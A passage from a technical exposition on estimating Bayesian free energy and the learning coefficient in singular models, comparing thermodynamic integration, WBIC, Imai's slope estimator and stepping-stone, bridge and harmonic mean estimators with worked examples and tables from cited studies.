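Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, worked out the size of the effect for models that contain the true distribution. Let t be n times the expected excess loss of a parameter. After the change of variables that simplifies the singularities, the parameter's excess energy on the observed data is t − √t·ξ, where ξ is a random function that describes the noise in the sample. As n grows, the power posterior gives t a weight proportional to

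t^(λ−1) · exp(−βt + β√t·ξ).

Without noise, ξ is zero and this is the Gamma distribution again. With noise, one integration by parts is enough to find the sum of two averages. The function t^λ · exp(−βt + β√t·ξ) is zero at t = 0 and at infinity, so its derivative integrates to zero. This gives

E_β[t] + E_β[t − √t·ξ] = 2λ/β.

The average excess energy on new data and the average excess energy on the observed data are therefore the same distance above and below λ/β. Averaged over data sets, that distance is the singular fluctuation, ν(β), and the height of the integrand above nL_n(w0) is

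λ/β − ν(β).

At β = 1, the average is λ − ν(1), not λ. Hayashi and colleagues use the same law without assuming that the model contains the true distribution, but they keep the 2012 theorem's other technical conditions.

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν equals d/2 at every temperature. Since λ is also d/2, the average excess energy at β = 1 is zero, even though the draws are scattered around the best fit. The normal-mean example, with 100 data points averaging 0.1, shows how this happens. At β = 1, the scatter of the draws raised the average energy to 0.50 above the minimum, which occurs at the sample mean of 0.1. If the true mean is 0, the energy there is also 0.50 above the minimum, so the average excess relative to the true mean is zero.

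The choice of which energy to subtract therefore matters. The true w0 is unknown, and the obvious substitute is the parameter that fits the sample best. In a regular model with one parameter, this substitution raises the measured excess by ½ on average and restores the simple λ/β. In a singular model, the gap between the energies at w0 and at the best-fitting parameter can be much larger. Watanabe's 2012 paper notes that this gap tends to the maximum of a random process over the whole set of best parameters, which it says is much larger than d/2. An error in the baseline shifts β times the excess energy by β times the error. If the baseline is 5 too low, the product is 5 too high at β = 1 but only 0.05 too high at β = 0.01.

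Random differences between data sets also affect the estimate of λ less at higher temperatures (smaller β). In Watanabe's 2012 theorem, the estimate of λ from the integrand's height has a noise term U·√(λβ/2), where U has mean zero and, if the model contains the true distribution, variance below 1. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1/log 1,000, or 0.145, this variance bound limits the noise's standard deviation to about 0.23. The noise shrinks only in proportion to √β, so a good estimate needs a small β that is still well above (λ+1)/n.

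### Is the singular fluctuation the curvature of the free energy?

Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, argues that ν equals the curvature of the free energy with respect to inverse temperature, up to a factor of ½. This conflicts with an earlier result, but if it is correct, thermodynamic integration would give ν as well as λ, because the curvature is the slope of the integrand.

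Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, quotes a limit that Watanabe proved for the variance of the energy at β = 1. Averaged over data sets, the variance tends to

λ + ν′(1),

where ν′ is the derivative of ν with respect to β. This agrees with the law for the height, since minus the derivative of λ/β − ν(β) is λ/β² + ν′(β). Plummer's identity would instead make the variance 2ν(1).

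Both papers start from the same definition at β = 1, which is half the sum, over data points, of the posterior variance of log p(x_i|w). Imai also averages over data sets and takes a limit as n grows. The papers disagree because a step in Plummer's proof replaces the sum of the variances with the variance of the sum. These are equal only if the covariances between different data points add up to zero, which in general they don't.

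The normal-mean example shows the difference. At β = 1, the variances for the 100 individual data points add up to 0.99, which gives the correct ν of about ½. The variance of the total energy is 0.50, because moving w improves the fit to some points and worsens it for others, and these changes largely cancel. Half of that variance is ¼. In a regular model with d parameters, the proposed identity would give d/4 instead of the correct d/2.

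Plummer's experiments don't test the identity, because they never compare the sum of the variances with the variance of the sum. They measure ν in a Gaussian mixture and in reduced rank regression (linear regression in which the matrix of coefficients has limited rank) at seven inverse temperatures from 0.25 to 2, and compare it with other measures of posterior spread and with the gap between training and test loss. The analogy with heat capacity is good, but on the plateau it describes λ.

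### Reading λ from the area, the height or the slope

We can estimate λ from the free energy by subtracting the energy of the best parameter and dividing by log n, which uses the area under the whole curve. We can also use the curve's height, by multiplying the average excess energy by β, or its slope, by multiplying the variance of the energy by β². The next table compares these three estimates without any noise, so every error comes from the model. It uses n = 10,000 and takes the height and slope at β = 0.1. The normal-mean model has a prior centred on the true mean with variance 1,000.

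| Model | True λ | Area: F/log n | Height: β × average | Slope: β² × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.5 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Power law | 10 | 8.36 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Normal mean, vague prior | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Excess loss w1²w2² | 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.387 | 0.375 |

F/log n is a poor estimate of λ, and the worst one in every row. The area F includes the prior-dominated range and the constant c, and dividing by log n reduces their effect very slowly as n grows.

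The height avoids these problems but needs the energy of the best parameter. With more than one temperature, we can do without it. On the plateau, a plot of average energy against 1/β is close to a straight line with slope λ, and the unknown baseline affects only where the line crosses the axis. A thermodynamic integration run already supplies the points for this plot. The simplest version uses two of them. Watanabe's 2012 paper shows that

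(average energy at β1 − average energy at β2) / (1/β1 − 1/β2)

converges to λ when both inverse temperatures are fixed multiples of 1/log n. In the normal-mean example of the previous section, β = 0.1 and β = 1 give (4.95 − 0.50)/(10 − 1), or 0.49. Fitting a line through several temperatures has the further advantage that a point from the prior-dominated range will visibly fall off it.

The slope needs neither the baseline nor a second temperature, because subtracting a constant from the energy doesn't change its variance. Imai proposed it as an estimator, evaluated at β = c/log n with c usually set to 1:

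λ̂ = β² × Var_β[nL_n(w)].

It is the limit of the two-temperature formula as the temperatures approach each other, but it comes from a single chain.

Imai's proof that the estimator converges to λ starts from Watanabe's expansion of the average energy, which is nL_n(w0) + λ/β, plus a noise term proportional to 1/√β, plus a bounded remainder. The derivative of the average energy with respect to β is minus the variance of the energy, and differentiating removes nL_n(w0). Multiplying by −β² then gives λ, plus a noise term proportional to √β, plus −β² times the derivative of the remainder. Since β = c/log n goes to zero as n grows, the last two terms vanish. The error is of order 1/√(log n), and its noise term is half as large as the noise term in the height.

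The proof needs a separate bound on the derivative of the remainder, because a bounded function can have a large derivative. Imai states without derivation that this derivative is smaller than (log n)^(−3/2), but that bound is too strong. When the excess loss is w1²w2², the derivative grows like log n, even without noise. The proof's conclusion still holds in this example, because multiplying by β² reduces the term to order 1/log n.

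### How well the estimators work on simulated data

Imai tested the slope on a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and an unknown mixing weight. The data came from a single standard normal distribution, for which λ is known to be 0.75. The table gives the mean over 1,000 simulations, with the standard deviation in brackets. The two-temperature estimates need two chains and the others need one.

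| Estimator | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at β = 1/log n | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.764 (0.139) |
| Variance of the energy at β = 1 | 0.866 (0.205) | 0.786 (0.272) |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 1.1/log n | 0.841 (1.023) | 0.798 (0.887) |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 2/log n | 0.863 (0.154) | 0.777 (0.137) |
| Two temperatures, 1/log n and 11/log n | 0.877 (0.109) | 0.778 (0.088) |

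The slope has the lowest bias, which falls from 0.085 to 0.014 as n increases. Its standard deviation doesn't fall over this range. In theory it should shrink like 1/√(log n), so halving it would require increasing n from a thousand to a trillion. Averaging over many data sets works much better, and with 100 data sets per estimate the standard deviation at n = 1,000 was 0.013. But this only works if one can simulate new data from a known distribution, and it doesn't change the bias.

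Imai emphasises bias, but total error matters more for a single data set. At n = 1,000, the root-mean-square error is about 0.14 for the slope and 0.09 for the estimate from the two most widely separated temperatures. The estimates from 1/log n and 1.1/log n are nearly useless because the two temperatures are too close together. The difference between their energies is small compared with the sampling errors of two separate chains, and the formula divides that difference by a small number.

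The slope also gave accurate estimates in a harder test, reduced rank regression, where the exact values of λ are known. Imai averaged the estimates over 100 simulated data sets for each of 15 combinations of true rank and fitted rank, with λ between 5.5 and 17.5. All 15 averages were within 2.5% of the exact value, and those where the fitted rank matched the true rank were within 1%. The estimates were too low in all ten cases where the fitted rank exceeded the true rank.

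Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, kept the average energy at 1/log n, which Watanabe calls WBIC, but replaced the second temperature with another quantity. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (WBIC − nT_n)/log n.

The empirical loss T_n is the average over data points x_i of minus the logarithm of the mean of p(x_i|w) under the ordinary posterior. nT_n can be used to estimate the missing baseline, nL_n(w0), because the two differ by a bounded amount. Calculating T_n requires a chain at β = 1, which thermodynamic integration runs anyway.

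They compared the estimators on data from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, with a mixture of two Poisson distributions as the model. The true λ is again 0.75. With 750 data points, their estimates averaged 0.758 with a variance of 0.0043, while Imai's averaged 0.754 with a variance of 0.0172. Both biases are tiny, so the main difference is the fourfold reduction in variance. Using two temperatures, 1/log n and 5/log n, gave an average of 0.773 and a variance of 0.0075.

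Takio and Suzuki attribute the lower variance of their formula to its denominator, log n. The numerator varied about as much as those of the two-temperature formulas, but log n is larger than their denominator, 1/β1 − 1/β2, when β1 = 1/log n. They say the theory behind the improvement is still incomplete.

The expansions in Hayashi and colleagues' paper suggest a reason for the low bias. On average, nT_n is nL(w0) + λ − 2ν(1), and WBIC is nL(w0) + λ log n − ν(1/log n). The bias of the new estimator is therefore about

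(2ν(1) − λ − ν(1/log n))/log n.

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, every ν equals λ and the bias cancels. In a singular model the bias doesn't cancel exactly, but it stays small if ν is close to λ at both temperatures.

The slope is also more sensitive to sampling errors. With independent draws from the Gamma distribution and a known baseline, the slope takes 2λ + 6 times as many draws as the height to reach the same accuracy, which is 7 times as many for λ = ½ and 26 times as many for λ = 10. Outliers make the difference larger. In one of Takio and Suzuki's runs, with a mixture of four normal distributions and a true λ of 1.25, the chain briefly moved to parameters with very low likelihood. Imai's estimator gave 4.07 and theirs gave 1.59, although both were close to 1.25 in the runs just before and after. When they added 50 artificial outliers to a normal chain of 4,000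 draws and moved the outliers further away, the error in the slope grew with the square of the distance, while the error in their own estimator grew linearly. Calculating the energy from a random mini-batch, as is common with neural networks, also inflates the variance and therefore the slope.

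## Can a single temperature replace the integral?

Thermodynamic integration needs a sampling run at every temperature on the ladder. But the free energy equals the average energy at one particular temperature, so a single run there would be enough. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average energy at β = 1/log n, Watanabe's approximation to that temperature. It takes much less computation than the full integral, but in tests it has usually overestimated the evidence, mainly because it barely changes with the width of the prior.

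### The temperature t*

F is the area under the curve between β = 0 and β = 1. Since this interval has length 1, F is also the curve's average height. By the mean value theorem, a continuous curve reaches its average height somewhere, so there is an inverse temperature t* between 0 and 1 at which

E_t*[nL_n(w)] = F.

Only one such temperature exists, because the curve strictly decreases. In the normal-mean example from the second section, with 100 data points and a prior variance of 10, F is 3.45 above the minimum energy, and the curve crosses that height at t* = 0.144.

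Vitoratou and Ntzoufras (2013), in *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison*, give t* a geometric meaning. The log of the posterior density divided by the prior density is F − nL_n(w). Averaging this over the power posterior p_t gives

F − E_t[nL_n(w)] = KL(p_t ‖ prior) − KL(p_t ‖ posterior),

where KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. At t* the left side is zero, so the power posterior there is equally far from the prior and the posterior.

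They also show that the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height F, to the left of t*, is the Chernoff information between the prior and the posterior. Statisticians use this quantity to bound the chance of error when deciding which of two distributions produced the data. In the normal-mean example it is 1.99. However, their algorithm estimates the whole curve before finding t*, and the curve already gives F.

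### Why 1/log n?

On the plateau, the curve's height is about nL_n(w0) + λ/β. The leading terms of F are nL_n(w0) + λ log n. Setting the two equal at β = t gives

λ/t = λ log n, so t = 1/log n.

The unknown λ and the unknown energy of the best parameter both cancel, so to leading order the same temperature works for every model the theory covers. It falls slowly as the amount of data grows, from 0.217 for n = 100 to 0.145 for n = 1,000 and 0.072 for n = 1,000,000.

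Watanabe's theorem, published in 2013, makes this precise. Under the same technical conditions as the expansion of F,

WBIC = nL_n(w0) + λ log n + U_n·√(λ log n / 2) + O_p(1),

where U_n has mean zero and tends to a normal distribution. The first two terms match those of F. The third is a random error of order √(log n), which grows with n, but more slowly than λ log n. It is the noise term in the height-based estimate of λ from the previous section, divided by β.

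This random term vanishes in regular models and in some singular ones. After the change of variables that simplifies the singularities, the noise is multiplied by a product of powers of the new coordinates. If one of the coordinates that determine λ has an odd power, the contributions from its positive and negative values cancel and the term vanishes. In the three-parameter network from the first section, the relevant powers are even, so the random term generally remains.

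The same theorem describes t* itself:

t* = (1/log n) · (1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms).

Watanabe illustrated the method with reduced rank regression, using six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 points each and computed WBIC for ranks 1 to 6. It was lowest at rank 3 every time. On average, rank 2 scored 3,018 higher than rank 3, and ranks 4, 5 and 6 scored 6.8, 12.2 and 16.6 higher. But this is one of the models in which the random term vanishes, and he didn't compare WBIC with the true free energy. The experiment shows that the ranking was right, but gives little evidence of how accurate the values were.

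The same chain can also be used to estimate prediction error. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the loss on new data and normally requires a chain at β = 1. Hayashi and colleagues derive a formula that computes it from the chain at β = 1/log n, using Imai's slope estimate of λ. But their bound on the error is of order √(log n)/n, and complexity contributes only λ/n to prediction error, so the bound is too loose to guarantee that the formula correctly ranks models with similar fit.

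### Tests against known evidence

Friel and colleagues tested WBIC on four kinds of model. They report log evidence, which is the negative of free energy, so the WBIC values in this part have the opposite sign, and a value that is too high means the free energy estimate is too low.

The first was the normal-mean model, which has exact answers. They simulated 100 data sets at each of four sizes from 50 to 10,000, with a prior variance of 10. The gap between t* and 1/log n was large at n = 50 and shrank as n grew. They then kept n at 50 and raised the prior variance from 10 to 100, then to 1,000. The error grew each time, and WBIC typically overestimated the evidence.

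The second test used two linear regressions that predict the strength of 42 specimens of radiata pine, one from the wood's density and the other from its density adjusted for resin. The third test used two logistic regressions that predict diabetes in 532 Pima women, one with four predictors and one that adds age as a fifth. The table shows average log evidences over 20 runs. The pine reference values are exact. For the Pima models with vague priors, the reference values come from Chib and Jeliazkov's method, which agreed closely with a normal approximation to the posterior. With the "unit information" priors, almost every method gave the reference value.

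| Model | Prior | Reference | WBIC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, density | Informative | −310.13 | −308.34 | +1.79 |
| Pine, adjusted density | Informative | −301.70 | −299.84 | +1.86 |
| Pine, density | "Unit information" | −327.23 | −331.04 | −3.81 |
| Pine, adjusted density | "Unit information" | −324.93 | −329.54 | −4.61 |
| Pima, four predictors | Vague | −257.23 | −251.49 | +5.74 |
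| Pima, five predictors | Vague | −259.86 | −253.49 | +6.37 |
| Pima, four predictors | "Unit information" | −244.34 | −244.34 | 0.00 |
| Pima, five predictors | "Unit information" | −242.96 | −242.96 | 0.00 |

In the first pine comparison, WBIC's errors for the two models nearly cancel. The exact Bayes factor in favour of adjusted density is 4,554. WBIC gave 4,469 on average in one set of runs, and the average log evidences in the table imply about 4,890. For the density model, t* was about 0.19, whereas WBIC uses 1/log 42, which is 0.27. More sampling wouldn't have helped, because the standard error of each WBIC value was only 0.01.

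For the Pima models with vague priors, the errors are larger and cancel less well. A long run of a sampler that jumps between the two models gave a Bayes factor of 13.96 in favour of the smaller one, while WBIC gave 9.30. Thermodynamic integration was also inaccurate. Its log evidences were too low by 3.7 and 4.2, its Bayes factor was 23.82, and it took about 11 times as long as WBIC.

Friel and colleagues conclude from the Pima results that WBIC could be useful with unit information priors, which carry about as much information as one observation. But the priors they print for the Pima models are centred on the best-fitting coefficients and have a variance 532² (about 283,000) times smaller than a unit information prior would. The energy therefore hardly varies under the prior, the curve is almost flat, and any temperature would have given the right answer. Most of the methods have standard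 errors of about 0.001, which fits this explanation.

The printed prior for the pine regressions is also too tight. It gives the intercept as much precision as 3,528 observations would, but there are only 42 specimens. This may explain why WBIC underestimated the evidence. With a tight prior the curve is nearly straight, so it reaches its average height near β = ½. WBIC uses the height at β = 0.27, which is above the average, so it overestimates the free energy.

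The fourth test used a mixture of normal distributions, a singular family of the kind for which Watanabe designed WBIC. The 50 simulated data sets came from three components with means −5, 0 and 5, at sample sizes of 50 and 1,000. Because the exact evidence wasn't available, Friel and colleagues used thermodynamic integration as the reference, with 40 temperature steps spaced by fifth powers. WBIC again tended to give higher evidence estimates than the reference. This isn't a hard test of singular behaviour, because a three-component model fitted to three well-separated clusters is effectively regular around each best parameter, apart from relabelling the components.

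### Why WBIC misses the width of the prior

The normal-mean model shows where most of the error comes from. If the prior has variance v and a mean close to the data's average, then for large n

F ≈ E_min + ½ log n + ½ log v, and

WBIC ≈ E_min + ½ log n.

WBIC leaves out the term ½ log v. The next table shows this for the running example with 100 data points, where WBIC always uses β = 0.217. The table gives both energies relative to E_min.

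| Prior variance | t* | F | WBIC | F − WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 3.45 | 2.29 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 5.76 | 2.30 | 3.45 |

Raising the prior variance from 10 to 1,000 adds 2.30 to F but only 0.01 to WBIC. The extra area lies near β = 0, while WBIC measures the curve's height on the plateau, which hardly depends on the prior's width.

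In this model, t* is close to 1/log(nv). Watanabe's choice of 1/log n is therefore nearly right when v = 1, which makes the prior a true unit information prior because each observation also has variance 1. With v = 1,000, n would have to reach about 10³⁰ before 1/log n came within 10% of t*, and even then F − WBIC would be 3.45. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that the leading terms agree.

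Each parameter with a vague prior adds error, so WBIC penalises extra parameters too little. In the Pima models, where each coefficient had a prior variance of 100, adding age raised the error from 5.74 to 6.37, so WBIC understated the evidence for the smaller model.

Moving the prior mean m away from the data's average ȳ also raises F, by about (m − ȳ)²/(2v), but again hardly changes WBIC. Friel and colleagues tried this with m = 1, v = 1 and data centred on 0. They describe the error as particularly bad and growing with the sample size, but their own formulas give an error that settles at about ½ as n increases.

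WBIC can put the evidence too low or too high, depending on the model and the prior. In the product model from the first section, with 10,000 data points and weights between −1 and 1, F is 2.72 above the energy of the best parameter if we ignore the noise in the data. WBIC is 3.49 above it, which puts the evidence too low, because the multiplicity of 2 lowers F more than it lowers WBIC. If the weights range from −10 to 10, F rises to 6.70 and WBIC only to 4.08, which puts the evidence too high. In the power-law model with λ = 10 and n = 1,000, F is 54.0 and WBIC is 69.1, so the evidence is too low. The difference, 15.1, is the constant log Γ(λ+1) in the free energy. WBIC usually put the evidence too high in the tests because most of them used vague priors.

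Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, corrects a different part of the error. WBIC is lower on average than nL_n(w0) + λ log n by the singular fluctuation ν(β) at β = 1/log n. Imai estimates ν from the same chain, as β/2 times the sum over data points of the posterior variance of log p(x_i|w), and adds it to the free energy. In Imai's own runs of the pine regressions, with the same informative priors, the correction changed the log evidence from −308.09 to −310.10 for density, very close to the true value of −310.13, and from −299.33 to −300.83 for adjusted density, still 0.87 above the true value. For a mixture of two normal distributions with 200 data points, it removed a little over half of an error of about 1.

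The correction does not account for the effect of the prior. In the normal-mean model, ν is about ½ for every prior in the table, while the error ranges from 0.11 to 3.45. Adding ½ improves the estimate for the vague priors but worsens it when v = 1. The near-perfect result for the first pine regression is therefore partly luck.

A different problem arises if the number of unknowns grows with the number of data points. Mononen (2014), in *A case study of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, studied Gaussian process regression, which fits an unknown function by treating its value at each data point as a separate unknown. In a simplified version, without correlations between points and without the terms that depend directly on the data, the best inverse temperature is

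1/log(1 + r) − 1/r,

where r is the variance of the function divided by the variance of the noise. This doesn't depend on n at all. It is 0.44 when the two variances are equal and 0.21 when the function's variance is 100 times the noise's. In the full model, the best temperature depends on both n and the noise.

Mononen also found that WBIC's error grows with the steepness of the curve at t*, because a small error in temperature causes a large error in the curve's height. The curve is steepest when the noise is low. On samples of 75 and 400 white wines, WBIC failed when the model fitted very well. The simplified formula did better in those cases, although it was derived under unrealistic assumptions.

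### Is a single temperature less noisy?

The results of the tests above depend both on how good the method is at the right temperature and on how close 1/log n is to that temperature. Friel and colleagues separated these two factors by comparing idealised versions of WBIC and thermodynamic integration in the normal-mean model. The idealised WBIC uses the true t*. The idealised thermodynamic integration draws β from the distribution p(β) that minimises the estimator's variance, draws a parameter from the power posterior at that β, and averages the energy divided by p(β).

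WBIC had lower variance than thermodynamic integration for every prior and data set tested. Their variances were about equal with one data point, but with 10,000, that of thermodynamic integration could be orders of magnitude larger.

Most of WBIC's advantage comes from comparing it with an estimator that draws the temperature at random, which people don't do in practice. In the example with 100 data points and v = 10, the variance per draw is about 196 for the random-temperature estimator and 24 for WBIC at t*. The 196 includes variance from differences in average energy between temperatures. It also depends on E_min, so measuring the data in different units would change it. A ladder avoids this extra variance by fixing the temperatures in advance. If the ladder is fine and its draws are independent and allocated across temperatures to minimize variance, its variance per draw in this example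 is also 24.

The comparison also leaves out the bias from using 1/log n in place of t*. With 100 independent draws, the standard error of WBIC in this example is 0.32, already much smaller than its bias of 1.16.

### When one temperature is enough

If two models fit the data very differently, the choice of temperature hardly matters. *On the limits of some Bayesian model evaluation statistics* (Nguyen, Gupta et al., 2025) proves that if a model has a single best parameter and meets some other conditions, WBIC divided by n tends to that parameter's loss for any sequence of inverse temperatures β with nβ → ∞. A model whose best loss is higher by a fixed amount per data point will therefore eventually lose, whether β is 1/log n or 1. This is why ranks 1 and 2 lost by thousands in Watanabe's experiment.

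The temperature matters when models fit about equally well and differ mainly in complexity. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, simulated data from two normal clusters and used WBIC to choose between one and four components. Using 1/log n gave the correct answer, two, while 10/log n gave three. They take this as a sign that WBIC is unstable, but WBIC is meant to estimate the free energy only at 1/log n. At 10/log n, the penalty is a tenth of λ log n. A more serious problem is that the margin at 1/log n was only 0.24, smaller than many of the errors above.

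Liu and Suzuki propose nT_n + λ log n instead, where T_n is the empirical loss from the previous section. If λ is known from theory, this formula removes the random error of order √(log n). It still omits the constant that depends on the prior, so it doesn't solve the problem of vague priors.

For model selection, the errors only need to be similar across models. They nearly cancelled in the first pine comparison because the two regressions had the same number of parameters, the same priors, and covariates on similar scales. *Differentiable Causal Discovery* uses a related argument for a cruder approximation.

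*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) computes WBIC from a simplified distribution instead of the power posterior. This simplification replaces λ with another coefficient. The paper proves that the method still selects a correct model as n grows, as long as the new coefficients rank the models in the same order as the true coefficients do.

If the models differ in size and have vague priors, WBIC's errors don't cancel, and neither more data nor longer chains will remove them. WBIC can still rule out the models that fit badly, using about as much computation per model as one ordinary posterior run. Separating the remaining models when they differ by only a few units requires a method that accounts for the whole path from the prior to the posterior.

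## How do stepping-stone and bridge sampling avoid the integral?

Thermodynamic integration estimates the average energy at a few temperatures and interpolates between them. Stepping-stone sampling and bridge sampling use draws from the same power posteriors, but they reweight the draws to estimate the change in free energy between neighbouring temperatures directly, so the only error is sampling noise. That noise depends on how much the neighbouring distributions overlap, which in a singular model is controlled by the learning coefficient.

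### A product of ratios

Because Z(0) = 1, we can write the evidence as a product over the ladder, in which every factor except the last numerator cancels:

Z(1) = [Z(β_1)/Z(β_0)] × [Z(β_2)/Z(β_1)] × … × [Z(β_K)/Z(β_(K−1))].

Take one of these ratios, between a hotter distribution at β and a colder one at β′, and write Δβ = β′ − β. Inside the integral for Z(β′), the likelihood term splits into exp(−Δβ · nL_n(w)) times exp(−βnL_n(w)). Dividing by Z(β) turns the second piece, together with the prior, into the power posterior at β. So

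Z(β′)/Z(β) = E_β[exp(−Δβ · nL_n(w))].

The right side is an average over draws at the hotter temperature. This is importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to learn about another. The stepping-stone estimator replaces each average with a sample mean, multiplies the means together and takes minus the logarithm to get F. It needs no chain at β = 1, since each ratio uses draws only from its hotter temperature. The raw exponentials would underflow to zero, so code subtracts the smallest energy before exponentiating and adds it back afterwards.

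Minus the log of a ratio is F(β′) − F(β), which is the area under the integrand between the two temperatures. For a small step, it expands as

Δβ × (average energy at β) − ½(Δβ)² × (variance of the energy at β) + …

The leading term is a rectangle as tall as the curve at its hot end, and the later terms correct for the curve's fall. These corrections are tiny on a fine ladder, where the method nearly agrees with thermodynamic integration, but they matter a lot on a coarse one. In the normal-mean example, the trapezoid rule at eleven evenly spaced temperatures gave an area of 26.5 instead of 3.45. Stepping-stone sampling on the same ladder, with 1,000 independent draws at each of the first ten temperatures, has a standard error of 0.08. With temperatures at fifth powers, its standard error is 0.04, while the trapezoid rule is off by 0.49. A bad ladder makes the stepping-stone estimate noisier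 but doesn't add a fixed error.

The estimate of Z is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is Z, provided that each chain has reached its target distribution and the chains at different temperatures are independent. Swapping parameters between chains makes them dependent, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The estimate of F is biased even when both conditions hold. The average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, so the estimated F is too high on average, by about half the relative variance of the estimated Z (its variance divided by Z²). In the evenly spaced example, this bias is only 0.003.

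### Tests on evolutionary trees

Xie and colleagues introduced stepping-stone sampling in 2011 for comparing models of evolution. *Make the most of your samples*, a later paper on the same problem, describes their two tests. On simulated data from a Gaussian model with a known marginal likelihood, stepping-stone sampling gave the most accurate estimate, thermodynamic integration also did well, and the harmonic mean did much worse. The other test used the chloroplast gene rbcL from ten green plants, for which the true marginal likelihood was unknown. Thermodynamic integration needed more temperatures than stepping-stone sampling to overcome its additional bias, and the harmonic mean gave a higher estimate than either.

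Xie and colleagues recommended placing most β values near the prior, at β = 0, by using evenly spaced quantiles of a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution. *Factors influencing estimates of HIV-1 infection timing using BEAST* used 100 of these quantiles. They are given by β_k = (k/K)^(1/0.3), which puts half of the values below 0.1 and a quarter below 0.01.

The advantage over thermodynamic integration in these tests comes from removing the discretisation error, so it would shrink with a finer ladder or a better integration rule. The harmonic mean's failure is much more serious, and calculating the variance of a single ratio shows why.

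### The cost of one jump

To get the variance of exp(−Δβ · nL_n(w)), we need the average of its square, which is exp(−2Δβ · nL_n(w)). By the ratio identity, that average is another ratio of normalising constants, Z(2β′ − β)/Z(β). The relative variance per draw is therefore

Z(β) · Z(2β′ − β)/Z(β′)² − 1.

On the plateau, Z(β) is proportional to β^(−λ), apart from a factor for the minimum energy that cancels here. With r = β′/β, the formula becomes

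(r²/(2r − 1))^λ − 1.

When β doubles, the relative variance is 0.15 for λ = ½ and 3.2 for λ = 5. The relative variance of the estimated ratio is this value divided by the number of draws.

Now suppose we skip the ladder and jump straight from the prior to the posterior. In the power-law model, up to negligible terms, the relative variance per draw is

(n/2)^λ/Γ(λ+1) − 1.

With n = 1,000, this is about 24 for λ = ½ and 2.6 × 10¹¹ for λ = 5. A relative standard error of 10% takes 2,400 draws in the first case and 26 trillion in the second. The number of draws needed grows like n^λ because the useful draws are those with excess loss around 1/n, and the prior puts about n^(−λ) of its mass there. A regular model with ten parameters has λ = 5, while a singular model with the same number of parameters can have a smaller λ and need far fewer draws.

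A general theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis leads to the same scaling. Micaletto (2026) uses it as a point of comparison in *Overlap, Not Moments*. Under the theorem, importance sampling needs about exp(KL) draws, where KL is the divergence from the sampling distribution to the target. For the jump from prior to posterior in the power-law model, exp(KL) is n^λ · e^(−λ)/Γ(λ+1), which is about 22 draws for λ = ½ and 56 billion for λ = 5.

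An unbiased estimate of Z can still be far off when the sample is too small. For λ = 5, the true F is 29.8. The best of a million prior draws typically has an excess energy of about 59, and that draw alone dominates the average, so the estimated F is around 72. The estimate of Z is correct on average only because a very rare run gives an enormous value.

Intermediate temperatures remove most of this variance. If we go from the prior to β = 1/128 and then double β seven times, the relative variances of the eight steps add up to about 31. With N draws at each temperature, the variance of the estimated F is roughly 31/N, compared with 2.6 × 10¹¹/N for the single jump.

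### Why the harmonic mean fails

We can also estimate a ratio from its colder end:

Z(β)/Z(β′) = E_β′[exp(+Δβ · nL_n(w))].

The sign in the exponent has changed, so the draws with the highest energy now get the largest weights. On the plateau, the relative variance per draw is

(1/(r(2 − r)))^λ − 1,

which is infinite once r reaches 2. At the colder temperature, the chance of an excess energy s falls off like exp(−β′s), while the squared weight grows like exp(2Δβ · s). If β′ is at least twice β, the weight grows at least as fast as the probability falls.

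The harmonic mean estimator is this reversed jump with β′ = 1 and β = 0, so r is infinite. *Multitree Generalized Steppingstone Sampling* (Holder, Lewis and colleagues, 2013) derives it as importance sampling with the posterior as the sampling distribution and the prior as the target. The paper also quotes the statistician Radford Neal, who called the estimator the "Worst Monte Carlo Method Ever" in the title of a 2008 blog post.

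In the power-law model the variance is finite because the excess loss can't exceed 1, but for λ = ½ and n = 1,000 the relative variance per draw is about 10^429. The average of exp(s) depends on excess energies up to 1,000, but the largest among N posterior draws is only about log N. The estimator therefore replaces the n^λ in 1/Z with roughly (log N)^λ. A million independent draws would typically give F ≈ 1.4, when the true value is 3.57, and another million would hardly change the estimate. This is why the estimate barely moved as the prior widened in Friel and Wyse's test.

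A safer version replaces the prior in the numerator with a density g that the user chooses:

1/Z = E_post[g(w)/(likelihood × prior)].

If g has thinner tails than the posterior, the ratio stays bounded. Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling*, call this the generalized harmonic mean estimator. They demonstrate it on a person who answers 2 of 10 questions correctly, with a uniform prior on the probability of a correct answer. The exact marginal likelihood is 1/11, or 0.0909. Using twelve draws, they get 0.092 from this estimator, 0.0945 by averaging the likelihood over the prior, and 0.0827 from importance sampling with a fitted density. The posterior in this example is almost half as wide as the prior, so even simple averaging works, and the example is weak evidence of how the estimator performs in harder cases. With many parameters, it is generally difficult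 to find a g with suitable tails.

### Starting from a fitted reference

Much of the cost in stepping-stone sampling comes from starting at the prior, which may be very far from the posterior. In generalized stepping-stone sampling, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2011, the path starts from a reference distribution g fitted to a pilot sample from the posterior:

p_β(w) ∝ [likelihood × prior]^β · g(w)^(1−β).

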